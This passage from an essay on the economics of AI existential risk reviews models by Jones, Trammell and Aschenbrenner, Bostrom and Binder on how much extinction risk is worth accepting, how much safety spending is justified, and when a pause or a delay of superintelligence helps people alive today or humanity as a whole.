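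Longer lives change the result because they are the same kind of good that extinction takes away. Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and additional years of life don't lose value the way additional wealth does. The case for taking a large risk with AI therefore rests much more on medicine than on wealth.

Giving more weight to the distant future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With infinite consumption, γ at 2 and almost no discounting, it falls to 3.1% if AI leaves the death rate unchanged, but rises to 91% if AI halves it. The second figure is high because the model assumes that the death rate would otherwise stay at 1% forever, and that births would not fall as people lived longer. If ordinary medicine could achieve the same improvement a century later, the gain from AI would be only temporary, and a permanent loss would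 again outweigh it.

The model also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population, although many people consider extinction much worse. It leaves out the possibility of waiting while researchers make AI safer. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, added that option. After fixing a coding error in August 2025, he found that pausing was best under some of his assumptions.

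### How much safety is worth buying

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) compared the value of lowering the risk with the cost. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its GDP in reduced economic activity to counter a risk of death of roughly 0.3%. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over 20 years, that is about 5% of GDP a year. In most of Jones's scenarios, spending at least 1% of GDP a year was justified even if the welfare of future generations was given no weight.

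Removing the whole 1% risk would be worth 5% of GDP a year, so a measure that removed a fifth of it would be worth about 1%. The same limit applies to output lost because of a restriction. If AI could raise growth from 2% to 10%, a complete halt would cost more than that within months, so it would have to remove a much larger risk to be justified. Safety research or compulsory testing might cost much less than the limit.

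Shulman and Thornley also argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes. They think democratic governments cannot base policy on the value of all future lives, because doing so would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

### When faster growth is safer

Jones's models assume that a world without advanced AI faces no risk of extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, drop this assumption. They distinguish between state risk, which comes from having a technology (such as a stockpile of nuclear weapons), and transition risk, which comes from developing it (such as an experiment that might go wrong).

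Faster progress can lower state risk because people spend less time in dangerous conditions. Suppose humanity faces a 0.1% risk of extinction every year until it has made another 100 years' worth of progress at the current pace, after which it is safe. The total risk is 9.5%. If progress is twice as fast, the dangerous period lasts 50 years and the total risk is 4.9%. If progress stops, the yearly risk never ends, and after 1,000 years the total is 63%.

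This assumes that safety eventually comes. To explain why it might, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a government that can give up consumption for safety:

consumption = A × x

yearly risk = k × A^α × x^β

Here A is the level of technology, x is the share of possible consumption that people keep, and k is a constant. With the example values α = 1 and β = 2, if technology doubles and people consume everything it makes possible, the risk doubles. If they instead keep their old level of consumption and spend the rest on safety, x falls by half and the risk falls to 2 × ¼ = ½ of what it was.

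A poor society has urgent uses for its income and accepts the growing danger. Once it is rich, it gains little from extra consumption and has more to lose, so it spends more on safety. The risk rises and then falls, like pollution in countries that industrialise and later pay for clean air. In one simulation, the risk is 0.1% a year today and peaks in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving all human-made dangers. Jumping ten years ahead now would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. Thorstad had objected that the danger in Aschenbrenner's earlier model came from consumption instead of technology, and the new version makes the risk depend directly on technology.

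The result requires β to be greater than α, because otherwise no affordable amount of safety spending can keep up with the danger. It also requires γ, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls, to be above 1. Otherwise people never give up enough consumption, and a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually, even under the policy they prefer.

Faster growth can increase the total risk if governments respond badly. A commenter on the forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* argues that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear losing to a rival, however rich they are. This objection is serious for AI because developers give competition as their main reason for not slowing down unilaterally.

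Progress also has to speed up evenly across technologies. Speeding up everything brings forward both vaccines and the ability to engineer viruses, but speeding up only virus engineering could be disastrous. The model therefore supports a general slowdown much less than it supports restricting one dangerous technology. A ban on AI alone would count as a general slowdown only if AI is the source of most future growth.

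Transition risk can also reverse the result. If doubling the speed of research doubles the yearly risk but halves the time needed, the total risk stays the same. If it quadruples the yearly risk, say because nobody has time to check for mistakes, the total doubles. A good safety policy can offset some of this, but stopping research always avoids the later experiments. Losing control of the first superintelligence, the most disputed AI risk, looks more like a transition risk than a state risk, so the case for speed is weakest there.

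Another difficulty, raised by a reader of *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth*, is that standing still may be better if the risk is low now but the peak ahead is very high. At a constant risk of 0.01% a year, a 50% chance of extinction would take about 6,900 years to accumulate. Someone who expected the peak to bring the same 50% chance within this century could reasonably prefer to wait, even if waiting forever would be fatal.

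Trammell and Aschenbrenner write in the abstract of the December 2025 version that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". A business newsletter, 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), took this as a case against any slowdown: "Risk is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." The 2024 paper says that it is not an argument against regulating risky technologies. In its model, growth makes people safer largely by leading them to adopt strict regulation sooner.

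### Bostrom's two arguments about delay

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, calculated that every second of delay in settling nearby galaxies means the loss of more than 10 trillion potential lives, even if all of them are biological. He still concluded that reducing existential risk should take priority over speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. If the future lasts one billion years, one percent of it is 10 million years, so lowering existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of that length.

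That argument counts everyone who might ever live. People now alive cannot wait 10 million years, and Bostrom noted in 2003 that anyone concerned only with them would have to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age first. Bostrom (2026) develops this second view in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, comparing humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a dangerous operation.

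On average, people have about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately, with a probability x of killing everyone, therefore gives a longer expected life than never launching it if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below 97%. The threshold depends heavily on the size of the gain. If superintelligence added only 20 years, it would be 33%. With 1,400 years but a 3% yearly discount on the future, it would be 44%.

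Few people propose never building superintelligence, so the more useful comparison is between launching it now and waiting. Suppose that safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk every year. Bostrom sets the yearly chance of dying from other causes at 1 in 40, to match the 40 years. His formula then gives:

| Risk if launched now | Expected years of life, launch now | Expected years of life, launch in a year | Best delay |
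|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,330 | 1,305 | None |
| 10% | 1,260 | 1,244 | None |
| 20% | 1,120 | 1,121 | 8 months |
| 50% | 700 | 752 | 9 years |
| 80% | 280 | 383 | 14 years |

If the initial risk is 20%, the one-year delay almost exactly breaks even. It cuts the risk by two percentage points, but 2.5% of people die before the launch. By the 2003 argument, the same reduction in risk would justify a delay of 20 million years.

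The yearly death rate of 1 in 40 makes short delays look more harmful than they are. Bostrom also reports that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the population. This rate is lower than 1 in 40 because most people alive today will die decades from now. With a death rate of 0.8%, waiting a year when the risk is 20% raises life expectancy from 1,120 to about 1,140 years, and waiting is beneficial at any risk above about 6%. At Ord's estimate of one in ten, at least a short delay is therefore in the interests of people now alive.

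Delay would help some people and harm others, which the average doesn't show. In the 20% example, launching a year later would lower the chance of surviving to benefit from 80% to 70% for someone with a 15% chance of dying within the year, but raise it from 80% to 82% for a healthy young person. Bostrom adds that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose. A treatment for ageing that didn't need superintelligence would favour a later launch, because nearly everyone could then wait with less risk of dying first.

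Bostrom recommends moving quickly until superintelligence is technically possible and then, perhaps, pausing briefly before using it widely. Researchers could study the actual system during that pause, so he expects a month of pausing then to improve safety more than a month of pausing now. This advice assumes that developers can contain an untested system while they study it. In a forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter who appears to be Bostrom writes that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct approach.

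### Can people make up for a delay?

A common reply to all these objections is that people can recover from a delay but not from extinction. A government that bans a safe technology can lift the ban ten years later, and everyone born after that still gets the benefits. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose research group wants the United States and China to pause frontier AI research temporarily, made a similar point when he told Semafor that people can enjoy the wealth AI might bring only if they first avoid its dangers.

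The reply is correct about humanity as a whole but not about individuals, since someone who dies in the ninth year of a ten-year ban never gets the cure. How much this counts against the ban depends on how many deaths during the ban the technology would have prevented. Even a successful superintelligence would need time to develop treatments and get them to patients, so 62 million deaths for each year of delay is close to an upper limit.

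Bostrom warns that a temporary pause could also turn into a permanent ban, especially if officials keep finding reasons to postpone the launch. If chips and training methods keep improving in the meantime, lifting the ban could cause a sudden jump in AI's abilities, which might be more dangerous than steady progress. Stopping chip development too would avoid the jump but make the restriction more burdensome.

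Humanity could also die out from another cause while it waits for superintelligence. Ord's estimates for risks other than AI add up to about 9% a century, or roughly 0.1% a year. If a safe superintelligence would remove those other risks, a ten-year delay has to cut the risk from AI by about one percentage point to leave humanity's overall chance of survival unchanged.

Binder (2021) compared these two risks in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Waiting improves the odds only while safety research lowers the AI risk faster than other dangers accumulate. If other dangers add 0.1% a year and research again removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk each year, waiting stops helping once the AI risk has fallen to about 1%, which takes about 22 years from a starting risk of 10%. Someone who cared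 only about humanity's survival would wait that long, but under Bostrom's formula for people now alive, with his death rate of 1 in 40, the best choice is to launch at once.
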